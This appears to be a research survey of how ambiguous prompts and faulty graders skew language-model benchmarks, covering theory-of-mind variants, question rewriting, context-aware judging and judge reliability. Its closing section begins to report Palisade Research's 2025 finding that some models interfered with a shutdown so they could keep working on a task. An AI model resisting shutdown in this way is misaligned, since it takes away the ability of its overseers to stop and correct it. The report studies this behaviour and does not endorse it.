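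Li and colleagues fixed twelve comparisons in advance (preregistered them), covering the first three instructions on each of four models. With twelve independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 46%. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11 and so on. Only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking the goal into steps remained significant (0.0032 × 12 = 0.038). The same instruction seemed to make GPT-OSS-120B worse, but that result was not significant after correction (0.0102 × 11 = 0.11).

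The last instruction was meant as a best case, since it comes close to pointing at the constraint. With it, DeepSeek R1 chose the constraint-respecting action 31 points more often when there was no constraint, while its accuracy when the constraint applied hardly changed. A test made up only of questions like Kévin's would not have shown this harm.

HOB contains an example of the opposite mistake. When Li and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions, the share of prompts on which it was right all ten times rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. Its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions where the constraint applied, but rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on questions where it didn't. The instruction had made the model less cautious, and the total rose because caution had led to so many wrong answers where the constraint didn't apply. An earlier version of the paper had treated gains of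 this kind as a sign that the instruction helped models to infer the constraint.

Li, Krishnan and Padman tried similar instructions on ten models and found much larger losses in accuracy. Every instruction lowered every model's accuracy on the questions without a constraint by about 28 points or more. Telling GPT-5.4 to "think step by step" lowered its accuracy by 47 points, compared with 0.3 points on the human-checked pairs. They collected their data in May 2026, before the human-checked pairs existed, and used a single judge model to mark the answers. The human-checked result is more trustworthy, but it isn't clear which of these differences caused the gap.

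Neither study shows whether prompting can help in general. The human-checked comparison used only one wording per instruction, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve where the constraint applied. It could have gained 18 points where the constraint was absent, but no instruction raised its score there by more than about 4.

### A grader with the wrong notes

In CORE-100, models choose one of two options, so simple software can read the answer. It could do so for at least 99.3% of each model's replies. Like Wunderlich's forced choice, the format also rules out conditional answers. Marking free-form advice requires a person or a judge model, and Li and colleagues found that a judge model can make serious errors on paired questions.

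They had GPT-5.4 mark 480 saved answers, 120 from each version of the questions, and compared its verdicts with the software's. One rubric, carried over from HOB, included notes on each scenario, which still described the original constraint even for questions where it had been removed. In the invented example, GPT-5.4 would have marked an answer about a cushion with notes describing an item that one person can't carry home.

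The judge agreed with the software every time on the three versions where the constraint applied. On the version without the constraint, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong, along with all 24 incorrect ones, so only one of the 120 answers passed. With a neutral rubric, the same judge agreed with the software on all 480 answers.

An evaluator who trusted the faulty rubric would have concluded that every model was far too cautious. A perfectly selective model would have scored close to 100% on one half of the pairs and close to zero on the other, giving it a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, the same as a model that always says "drive". The scores for the other three versions would not have revealed the fault.

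HOB's original marking didn't have this fault, because its notes said the constraint was gone. But when two people re-marked 300 of those answers, they agreed with the judge least often on the questions without a constraint (87% for one and 75% for the other, compared with 89% to 97% elsewhere). HOB's finding that 12 of 14 models did worse once the constraint was gone therefore depends on the answers its judge marked least reliably, as well as on pairs that differed in more than the constraint.

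## The transparent container and tests of understanding other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Psychologists developed many tests of it for children, and AI researchers now give written versions to language models. These tests often depend on unstated facts about what a character has noticed, just as the questions about car washes and couches depend on unstated physical facts.

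In one standard test, a child learns that a crayon box holds sweets and then has to predict what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. The right answer is crayons, so the child has to separate what they know from what the other person believes.

### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 a written version of this kind of test. In the story, a bag is full of popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label and is delighted with her find. Kosinski measured how the model would complete one sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag and another about what she loves eating. The intended answer to both is "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 strongly favoured it. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models.

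Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent. He removed the sentence about Sam being unable to see inside and added that the plastic is clear, "so you can see what is inside". The intended answer is now "popcorn". GPT-3.5 gave these probabilities:

| Bag | Sentence to complete | Chocolate | Popcorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | "She believes that the bag is full of" | 99% | 0% |
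| Opaque | "She loves eating" | 82% | 14% |
| Transparent | "She believes that the bag is full of" | 95% | 0% |
| Transparent | "She loves eating" | 36% | 58% |

The model was wrong about Sam's belief but right about her taste in food. An earlier version of the paper had reported errors on both. Ullman traced the error about food to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which raised the probability of "chocolate" to 53% and made it the preferred answer. Because an extra space doesn't change the prompt's meaning, the food result was too fragile to support a conclusion either way. The belief result was much more lopsided, at 95% to 0%.

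The model also failed on other variations. It still predicted that Sam would think the bag held chocolate when she couldn't read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

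These results are out of date because later models have replaced GPT-3.5. The argument still matters, but it holds only if the altered story tests the same ability as the original.

### Editing one phrase at a time

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step that models were missing. They used 14 stories with transparent containers and ran each version 20 times on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves ice cream or jam.

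Answering "ice cream" requires inferring that a transparent container shows its contents, that someone reading its label will also look at the container, and that someone who looks at ice cream will recognise it. Pi and colleagues stated these inferences in separate versions of the story.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
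| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| The same, but she recognises what it says | Not tested | 27% |
| The same, but she visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

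On the unedited stories, both models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the stories led them to favour the label. Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, which suggests that the word wasn't the problem. Stating that Anna looks at the container helped, but both models stayed below 50%. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 mainly failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents.

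The last two versions are controls, much like the irrelevant clauses in CORE-100. Both are about as long as the successful edit, and neither states that Anna knows what is in the container. Yet the version in which she "visualises" the contents raised GPT-4's score by 35 points, about half the full gain of 69. That sentence also draws attention to the contents, and a reader could take it to mean that she sees them. When the last phrase was about the writing on the container, the score was 13 points lower than when Anna simply looked. So part of the improvement seems to depend on whether the final sentence draws attention to the contents or the label.

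The edits also leave some doubt about which step failed, because no version said both that anyone can see inside the container and that Anna looks. GPT-4 may have failed to infer that looking would show her the contents, or that she would recognise the ice cream when she saw it. The safest conclusion is that it didn't connect the transparent container with what Anna would learn by looking at it.

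The results are evidence against the idea that GPT-4 could only repeat answers to familiar tests, because the edited stories were no closer to the standard version than the unedited ones. They also show that GPT-4 didn't reliably make an inference most people would consider obvious.

### When a revision gives away the belief

The story never mentions that Anna notices the container's contents. She can hardly read the label without looking at the container, but a large label could hide what is inside. The story does mention that she reads the label just before she is delighted, so a reader who follows Grice's expectation of relevance may conclude that the label caused her delight.

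Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe this in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* as a side effect of turning a scene into text, because someone watching the scene can ignore unimportant details. They imagine adding that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. Both facts are obvious from the situation, but stating them might suggest that she has to rely on the label.

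Stating that Anna looks at the container therefore adds a small detail that the author may have omitted by accident. The omission explains only part of the failure, because GPT-4 was still wrong 60% of the time after that edit.

Stating that she recognises what is inside goes further. The story has already established that the container holds ice cream, so the new sentence settles what Anna believes. To check whether a revision has given away the inference, an evaluator can take out the fact that the model is supposed to reason from, in this case by making the container opaque:

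- **If Anna only looks at the container,** the answer changes back to "jam". A model has to use the transparency to get both versions right.
- **If she recognises what is inside,** the answer stays "ice cream". The transparency no longer matters.

After the second edit, the item still tests whether a model can apply a belief it has been given, ignore a false label and connect Anna's delight to what she likes eating, but no longer whether it can infer a belief from what someone can see. GPT-3.5 did poorly even on the remaining steps. GPT-4's 90% shows that it could usually do them, which makes the edit useful for diagnosis, but an evaluator shouldn't report that figure as a corrected score for theory of mind.

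A revision can safely describe the objects and the characters' actions. It should not state the belief that the question asks about, or any fact that makes that belief obvious without the intended inference.

Whether the original failure counts against a model's theory of mind depends on which steps belong to that ability. Hu and colleagues warn that a model may fail altered stories because they add other demands, such as understanding transparency. Pi and colleagues say the step from looking to recognising is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. Their view seems stronger here, because the bag was changed in order to change what the character could see. A test-taker who can't use that information lacks part of the ability the test measures.

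### What people answer

Ullman called his changes trivial but didn't test them on people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested four of the changes on 757 people, using stories about moved objects. In the standard story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. A test-taker who is asked where John will look for the cat when he comes back should answer "the basket".

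The four changes were:

- **Transparent containers.** John should see the cat in its new place.
- **"On" instead of "in".** The cat sits on top of the basket and then on top of the box, again in plain view.
- **A warning.** Mark tells John that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him.
- **A question about Mark.** He moved the cat himself, so he should look in the box.

People generally gave the intended answers to the last two items. On the first two, they tended to answer, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, that John would look where he had left the cat. Those two items therefore fail the check from the first section, because competent people don't converge on the intended answer.

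The wording probably explains why. "When John comes back home, where will he look for the cat?" could mean where he will go first as he arrives or where he will look once he has seen the room. If it means the second, he hardly needs to look for the cat. The stories also state that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader may take to mean that he still expects to find the cat in its old place. Strachan and colleagues point out that the two changes that misled people are the ones in which the character can learn the truth only after returning.

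The version with the warning is fairer because John learns about the move before he gets back. Both GPT models failed it while people generally passed, so it is better evidence of a weakness in those models than the transparent-container tests are.

The altered stories in this experiment, printed in full in the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, involve a cat, a carton of juice and some biscuits, with no misleading labels. Hu and colleagues and Pi and colleagues both cite the experiment as evidence that people also struggle with the transparent, mislabelled bag, but it didn't test that story. It therefore provides no human score to compare with GPT-4's 20% on the container stories.

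### Asking what is likely instead of what is certain

Strachan and colleagues also found that one model's apparent failure came largely from how the question was asked. The test involved faux pas, which are remarks that hurt someone because the speaker doesn't know, or has forgotten, something important. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is "no".

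GPT-4 scored below people on this test, although it matched or beat them on the others, including those on recognising irony and hints. In nearly all their errors, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 replied that the story didn't give enough information, which is literally true. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker did know.

The researchers considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer that the speaker didn't know. They might consider that possibility but be unable to choose it over others. Or they might identify it as the most likely explanation but not state it without proof. To test these explanations, the researchers asked the models whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, and GPT-3.5 also improved greatly.

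The new question changed how much evidence an answer needed, but added no facts about Lisa or the curtains. The researchers also marked the original answers more generously, giving credit to any response that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility, but this had much less effect and raised scores only slightly.

But every story in the test contained a faux pas, so a model could get full marks by always answering that the speaker didn't know. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three different endings. In one, Michael was an awkward child who wrote poetry at school. Years later, he meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion. She makes one of three remarks:

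- She remembers an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he isn't coming, which implies that she hasn't recognised Michael.
- She asks where the bar is, which implies nothing either way.
- She asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she has recognised him.

GPT-4's answers changed in the right direction in both comparisons with the neutral remark. The new wording hadn't simply forced it to choose an answer, since it declined to choose in 42 of 90 runs with the neutral remark, compared with 6 for the faux pas and 17 for the remark that implied knowledge.

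Meta's LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original test, but on this one its answers didn't differ reliably between the neutral remark and the one that implied knowledge. For every story, it also answered that someone had said something inappropriate, even when the speaker only asked for directions to the bar. Its high score on the original test probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker lacked the knowledge and had caused offence.

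When GPT-4 explained a correct answer without being asked, the explanation was often circular. For example, it said that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she spoke without realising that they were. The test shows that GPT-4 could identify the likelier belief and respond to relevant evidence, but not that it reached its answers as a person would.

The question about one of the stories was ambiguous, which no change in the model could fix. In the story, Alice tells Emma that she is sorry about Emma's entry in a story competition. Emma asks what she means, and Alice replies, "Oh nothing." The test asks whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard the results. She didn't when she first spoke, but she probably did by the end. Both people and models sometimes answered "yes", and the researchers accepted that answer for this story.

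### Reworded belief tests in 2025 and 2026

Small changes can still mislead recent models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models perform at human level on many theory-of-mind tests, but that this performance breaks down when the format changes slightly. This is broadly right, but it matters which changes cause the failures and whether the altered items have sound gold answers.

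de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because models might have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model, which they ran with and without extended reasoning. Each story had two questions. A correct answer with sound reasoning earned full marks, and a partly correct or corrected one earned half.

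| Story | Four models with reasoning | Claude without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box of toys, labelled as shoes | Full marks, except one half mark for Grok | Half marks |
| Trusted friend reveals what is in the box | Full marks, except one half mark for R1 | Full marks |
| Flower moved between transparent containers | Zero, except half marks for GPT-5 | Zero |
| Flower moved from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | Zero | Zero |
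| Phone call warns that the flower will move | Full marks | One half mark, one full mark |

The models with reasoning did well on the stories about the mislabelled box, the friend's advice and the phone call, but badly on the two kinds of story that had misled people in the earlier experiment.

de Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail those two because solving them requires a mental picture of the room. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about the original bag, noting that language models have never seen a transparent one. Lack of visual experience is a weak explanation for the new results. People have plenty of it, and they tended to give the same "wrong" answers. The models also handled the see-through shoe box, which depends on much the same knowledge.

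The unclear timing of the question is at least as likely a cause, but habit may also have played a part. In its reasoning about the flower on the chest, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and never considered whether the character would see the flower on entering the room. A better question would be, "After looking around the room, where does he think the flower is?" This makes the timing clear without stating what he believes. If the containers were opaque, the answer would still change to the old place.

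The new stories have other wording problems. One question, placed after the friend's advice, reads, "Jake is a shoe enthusiast, he is delighted to find it. True/False?" R1 first inferred that Jake expected toys and so had no reason to be delighted. It then treated his delight as a fact stated in the story and answered "true", at least partly because it failed to distinguish the story from the question.

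Follow-up questions could also give hints. In a story where Jake himself puts toys in the box and writes the false label, Claude, tested without reasoning, first answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. Asked "Why?", it replied, "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer to toys. The researchers gave it partial credit for finding the solution, although it had clearly treated the question as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

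With only one story for each kind of change, these results can't give a reliable failure rate. They support de Haan and colleagues' narrower conclusion that reasoning makes models more consistent at finding answers they could already reach. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

More reasoning doesn't always make a model better at judging when a belief is false. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from a study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025), who tested models on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories about moved objects. Some questions concern a character with a false belief and others a character whose belief is true. OpenAI's o3-mini scored as follows at three levels of reasoning effort:

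| Reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more effort, the model became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, so its average hardly changed. This suggests that it increasingly answered as if characters were mistaken. The larger o1 model didn't show the same trade-off. As effort increased, its accuracy rose from 37% to 49% on true beliefs and stayed above 95% on false ones. On a test with only false-belief stories, both models would have scored close to 100% at high effort.

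## Benchmark questions rewritten so that the intended answer is clear

Question-answering benchmarks contain thousands of questions, too many to check one by one as researchers can with a few dozen belief stories. Many of the gold answers depend on one reading of an unclear question. Huang and colleagues, whose paper is named after the question about the richest club in "the championship", used language models to find and rewrite such questions. They wanted to know how many of the models' apparent failures were caused by unclear wording.

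### Finding and rewriting the unclear questions

The experiment used four benchmarks. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one document. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA. FRAMES questions chain several facts together, such as who was king of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in American history.

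The work had four steps:

1. A classifier, the small model Qwen3-4B, labelled each question as fully specified or underspecified and gave its reasoning.
2. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash answered the questions.
3. One of those two models rewrote the underspecified questions. It saw the original question, the gold answer and the classifier's reasoning.
4. The other model answered the rewritten questions, and the gold answers stayed the same.

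The classifier flagged 15.9% of TriviaQA and 53.4% of FRAMES as underspecified, with the other two benchmarks in between. These shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with existing labels only 71% of the time and with experts' labels 77% of the time. If it mislabelled 29% of clear questions and 29% of unclear ones, it would flag at least 29% of any benchmark, even one with no unclear questions. It flagged only 15.9% of TriviaQA, so its error rates must differ there, and no single adjustment can correct all four shares.

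Some of the errors come from treating a hard question as an unclear one. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper, describes two clear requests that were flagged this way. Qwen3-4B classified a request to name the continents of five cities as underspecified because Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia. An improved version of the classifier flagged a request for a joke about a bird native to Antarctica, on the mistaken grounds that there are no such birds.

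People differ on how unclear a request must be to count as underspecified. Human annotators labelled a request for a playlist of 1990s hits as underspecified, though most people could make a reasonable playlist from it. The annotators of AmbigNQ, an earlier dataset drawn from Natural Questions, found more than one question-and-answer pair for half of the searches. Huang warns that these annotators drew finer distinctions than the makers of other datasets, so that proportion may not be representative.

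### How far the scores rose

Huang and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which measures how well the words in each answer match those in the gold answer, and with Nvidia's answer accuracy measure, in which a judge model compares the two. The table shows the scores on the underspecified questions before and after rewriting.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, answer accuracy | Gemini, F1 | Gemini, answer accuracy |
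|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

A few of the gains quoted in the paper's text differ from those in its main table. The scores above come from the appendix, which lists both original and final values, so readers can calculate the gains.

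All but one of the 16 scores rose. Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA fell by 1.6 points, while its answer accuracy rose by 3.3. The word-counting rule may explain the difference, because a rewrite that leads a model to add details can lower F1 even if it produces more correct answers. When GPT-4o answered the rewritten question about Siam, it wrote "King Prajadhipok (Rama VII)". The gold answer was "King Prajadhipok", so the extra words lowered the F1 of a correct answer to 0.67.

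The rewriting affected only the flagged questions, so the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. If the other questions kept their scores, GPT-4o's F1 would rise by about 0.159 × 7.8 = 1.2 points on TriviaQA and 0.534 × 17.2 = 9.2 points on FRAMES.

### What the rewriter gave away

Huang and colleagues instructed the rewriter to keep the question's core intent and to make sure that the gold answer would fit the new version "without dispute". These aims conflict whenever the gold answer is doubtful. They describe their experiment as an upper-bound analysis, because a rewriter that knows the answer can do more than clarify the question.

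Gemini rewrote the championship question to ask which English Premier League club generated the highest revenue, based on the most recent financial reports. With this wording, GPT-4o changed its answer from Leicester City to Manchester City, the gold answer.

The rewrite defines "richest" as having the highest revenue, which makes the question clearer because a reader could also think of profit or the owner's wealth. It asks for the latest figures, so the answer depends on when someone asks, and the gold answer can go out of date. It also moves the question to the Premier League. GPT-4o had apparently answered about the second division, and the rewrite doesn't show that its answer was wrong for that division.

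The original searcher may have meant the top league, but the main reason to think so is the gold answer. A rewriter that hadn't seen that answer could just as well have specified the second division. The rewritten question is therefore different from the one GPT-4o first answered, and the higher score shows that GPT-4o can name the Premier League club with the highest revenue. Accepting the right answer for either league would be a fairer repair.

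Other rewrites in the paper range from useful clarification to giving away part of the answer:

| Original question | Gold answer | What the rewrite does |
|---|---|---|
| Which month came second in the Roman calendar? | April | Specifies the early calendar and adds that March came first |
| What informal category covers Rutgers and many Ivy League universities? | Colonial colleges | Asks for a category based on their founding in "the colonial period" |
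| Who owns the majority of the US debt? | Japan and China | Asks for the two foreign countries that hold the most |
| Who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811? | Almroth Edward Wright | Names the composer as Franz Liszt and the disease as typhoid fever |

The calendar question was ambiguous, because February came second in the later Roman calendar. But the rewrite turns a question about Roman history into one about which month follows March. Specifying "the earliest Roman calendar" would have removed the ambiguity and kept the question about Roman history.

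The gold answer to the debt question was faulty, because Japan and China together hold far less than half of the US debt. Gemini's original answer, the US government itself, at least attempted to address the question as worded. The rewriter changed the question to preserve the gold answer.

The vaccine question was hard but not underspecified, because anyone who can identify the composer and find out how his father died will reach the same answer. The model was meant to work out those steps, but the rewrite supplies them all. It also misnames the father, Adam Liszt, as Franz Liszt Sr. The rewrite of the Siam question also supplies the intended inference. It names the Bath School bombing and gives its date, so the model no longer has to work out which attack ranks sixth.

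### Measuring the hints

Huang and colleagues checked whether the rewritten questions shared more words with the gold answers than the originals did, using the same F1 formula and two similar measures. Overlap rose significantly in seven of the eight sets of rewrites. On Natural Questions, it rose from 0.049 to 0.077 in one set and to 0.107 in the other. Even a 20-word question that contained a two-word answer in full would score only 0.18.

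Shared words can't explain all the gains, though. In the HotpotQA set that the paper labels as the one GPT-4o answered, overlap hardly changed (0.0606 to 0.0611), yet GPT-4o's F1 on HotpotQA rose by 17 points. But a rewrite can also give away an inference without using any word of the answer. "Typhoid fever" shares no words with the answer "Almroth Edward Wright", but including it in the question removes most of the reasoning needed to identify him.

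A more direct test would be to give the rewriter questions that were already clear, along with their gold answers, and tell it to add context. If scores on those questions rose as much as scores on the unclear ones, hints about the answers would explain most of the gain. An evaluator could also hide the gold answers and have the rewriter produce one version of each question for each plausible reading. People could then decide which versions the gold answer fits and write new answers for the others.

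The upper bound implies that many of the failures had causes other than underspecification. On FRAMES, GPT-4o's answer accuracy was 72.8 points short of perfect before rewriting and 48.5 points short afterwards, so the rewrites removed about a third of the shortfall, even though they were written with access to the gold answers. The proportion was about the same on HotpotQA. The upper bound isn't strict, because the classifier still flagged between 14% and 28% of the rewrites as underspecified, and better rewriting might raise the scores further.

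Revisions of expert-level tests raise the same problem of interpretation. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a checked and partly revised edition of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. All the models tested scored substantially higher on the revised questions, but they gained less on the full set, where most questions were unchanged. Their calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, also fell. GPT-5.2's dropped from 63 to 28 on the revised questions.

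Flawed questions can make a model look overconfident, because a confident, correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is mistaken. But the fall in calibration error isn't independent evidence that the revisions were fair. If a model is 90% confident throughout and its accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, the gap shrinks from 60 points to 30 whether the revision corrected a mistake or supplied a hint.

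### Questions with no single right answer

All these repairs depend on a question having one correct answer, or one for each reading, but many questions people ask chatbots have neither. The best reply to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure, and evaluators who don't know that may judge the reply by its style.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, examined 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models. GPT-4o sorted them into types, and a query could have more than one:

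| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |

The 76% figure includes open-ended queries, which allow many good answers, some of which would suit almost anyone. Only the 18% of queries in the incomplete group lacked information that a model needed to give a meaningful answer. The researchers also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro classify each query by whether it needed more context. All three classified 1,881 queries, or 53%, as needing it.

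For each of those queries, a model wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For someone making a first pumpkin pie, the questions covered dietary needs, the number of servings and the time available. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models considered important, then had GPT-4o choose one answer to each so that the answers were consistent. The resulting list describes an imaginary user, who might want a dairy-free pie for four people in under two hours.

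The researchers also asked 251 people to check the lists for 154 queries. Majorities considered about 90% of the answer sets realistic. They considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important, although three models had unanimously approved all of them.

### What context did to the judges

Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, both did. For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 queries, and five judge models evaluated the full set. Each judge chose the better response or declared a tie.

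The researchers measured agreement as the share of judges who chose the most common verdict, so if two of three people agree, agreement is about 67%. Without context, agreement among people was between 66% and 71%, only slightly above the 63% that three people would average by choosing at random among the three options.

Context raised people's agreement by 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. The judge models' agreement rose by 3 to 11 points, and all six increases were significant.

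Some of this improvement may come from different instructions. The judge models only had to decide which response was better when they had no context, but with context their prompt also told them to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that incorporated more of them. People likewise had to rate each response against every follow-up answer before giving a verdict. Judges who all count the same items will agree more often, even if the items matter little to a real user, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about the user from the effect of having a checklist.

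The checklist changed how often ties occurred. Without context, the judge models declared a tie in 6% to 8% of cases, depending on the pair. With context, they did so in less than 1%. People, however, declared ties more often with context in five of the six comparisons. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people have no clear preference when both responses meet the user's needs, while judge models magnify small differences in how many items each response covers.

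### Rankings that changed

The comparison of GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash shows how the rankings moved. Each figure is the share of queries on which most judges preferred that model, and the remaining queries were ties.

| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | Judge models: GPT-4o | Judge models: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
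| Models and judges | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

The second row is the best test of whether missing context had distorted the original ranking, because it uses the same responses as the first row. The judge models reversed their preference between those two conditions for all three pairs of models, although one of the other two pairs was nearly tied at first. People didn't reverse their preference for any pair. The claim that context alone can overturn a ranking therefore depends on the judge models and their checklist.

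In the third row, the responses have changed too. The models received a list of the user's needs, averaging about nine items, and the judges assessed how well the responses met them. Both human and model judges rated GPT-4o above Gemini at this. But adapting an answer to a detailed list is a different task from answering a short query, so the third row doesn't show that the first was wrong. A company choosing a model for a product that stores details about its users would want the third result, though the first might still be more useful if users type a single line and leave.

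Context also changed the reasons judges gave. The share of explanations that relied on surface features such as tone or length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and more explanations concerned relevance, correctness and the user's needs. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into these categories. Some shift of this kind was almost certain, because the judges had instructions to check the user's needs.

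### Whom the default answers suit

The researchers tested which kinds of user a model's answers suit when the model isn't told who is asking. They had GPT-4o answer queries without context, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each answer's relevance to different kinds of user on a scale from 1 to 5. They used up to 1,000 queries for each user characteristic, such as age or expertise.

The ratings were higher for people from Western cultures, people on middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. They were also higher for people with a basic understanding of the subject than for experts. Malaviya and colleagues describe this as a possible bias towards users who are WEIRD, a psychology acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

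The evidence is stronger for age and culture than for income. People rated 75 of the answers, 25 for each characteristic, and the researchers compared their ratings with Gemini's. The rank correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. The finding about income therefore rests largely on Gemini's ratings of what richer and poorer people would find relevant. The researchers say that the conclusion needs closer agreement between people and models.

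Even so, the method can detect when a model's default answer suits only some readers, which an ordinary comparison would miss. Developers also leave details such as the reader's age and knowledge out of their prompts, and a default that happens to suit the evaluator will look like good performance. If every judge is a middle-aged adult with a basic knowledge of the subject, nobody will notice that the answer is no use to a 14-year-old beginner or a specialist.

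### Fixing the answer or stating the criteria

Rewriting works best when each reading of a question has a definite answer. Once an evaluator specifies the league, year and measure of wealth, the richest club is a matter of fact, and simple software can mark the answer. Adding context is more suitable when the best answer depends on the user. Rewriting the coffee question to ask about people with high blood pressure would give it a clear answer, but the question would no longer test how a model handles the vague version that people actually ask.

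The two repairs also differ in who receives the missing information. A rewritten question gives it to the model being tested, which can hint at the answer. Criteria can go to the judge alone, which avoids that danger but can be unfair to the model. If only the judge knows that the user has high blood pressure, a model that describes the benefits of coffee for healthy adults will lose to one that happens to mention blood pressure. That comparison is reasonable for studying what models assume by default, but it doesn't measure well whether a model can follow a user's requirements, because the model never saw them. Some coding benchmarks have a similar problem when hidden tests check for things the task never mentioned.

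Stating the criteria helps only if the judge applies them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose scoring rules list what a good reply should contain. The researchers kept each conversation and reply the same but had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the criterion. For instance, a reply that passed for recommending a visit to a doctor should fail once the criterion rewards omitting that advice. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's replies and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

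Rates this low suggest that the judge often assessed whether a reply was good in general and gave little weight to the criterion. Even a perfect judge might not change its verdict every time, because a reply that gives no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives a wrong dose", and the researchers only spot-checked the quality of the reversals. An evaluator who adds context can run a similar check by keeping two responses fixed and changing one fact about the user. If the pie has to be dairy-free in one version and gluten-free in the other, a judge that prefers a dairy-free recipe made with wheat flour in both cases isn't using the context.

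## Shutdown instructions and what changed when their priority was made clear

When a model's instructions for a task conflict, the prompt needs to specify which one takes priority. Researchers have disagreed about one such conflict, in a test of whether models let people shut them down. All the models are able to stop, so the test measures their propensity to do so.

### A task that ends in a shutdown

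In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI agents, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown and carried on with their task. In the test, a model works through a series of easy maths problems, requesting each one with a typed command, and has to submit its answers at the end. Partway through, a message warns that the next request will shut down the machine, which would prevent the model from finishing.

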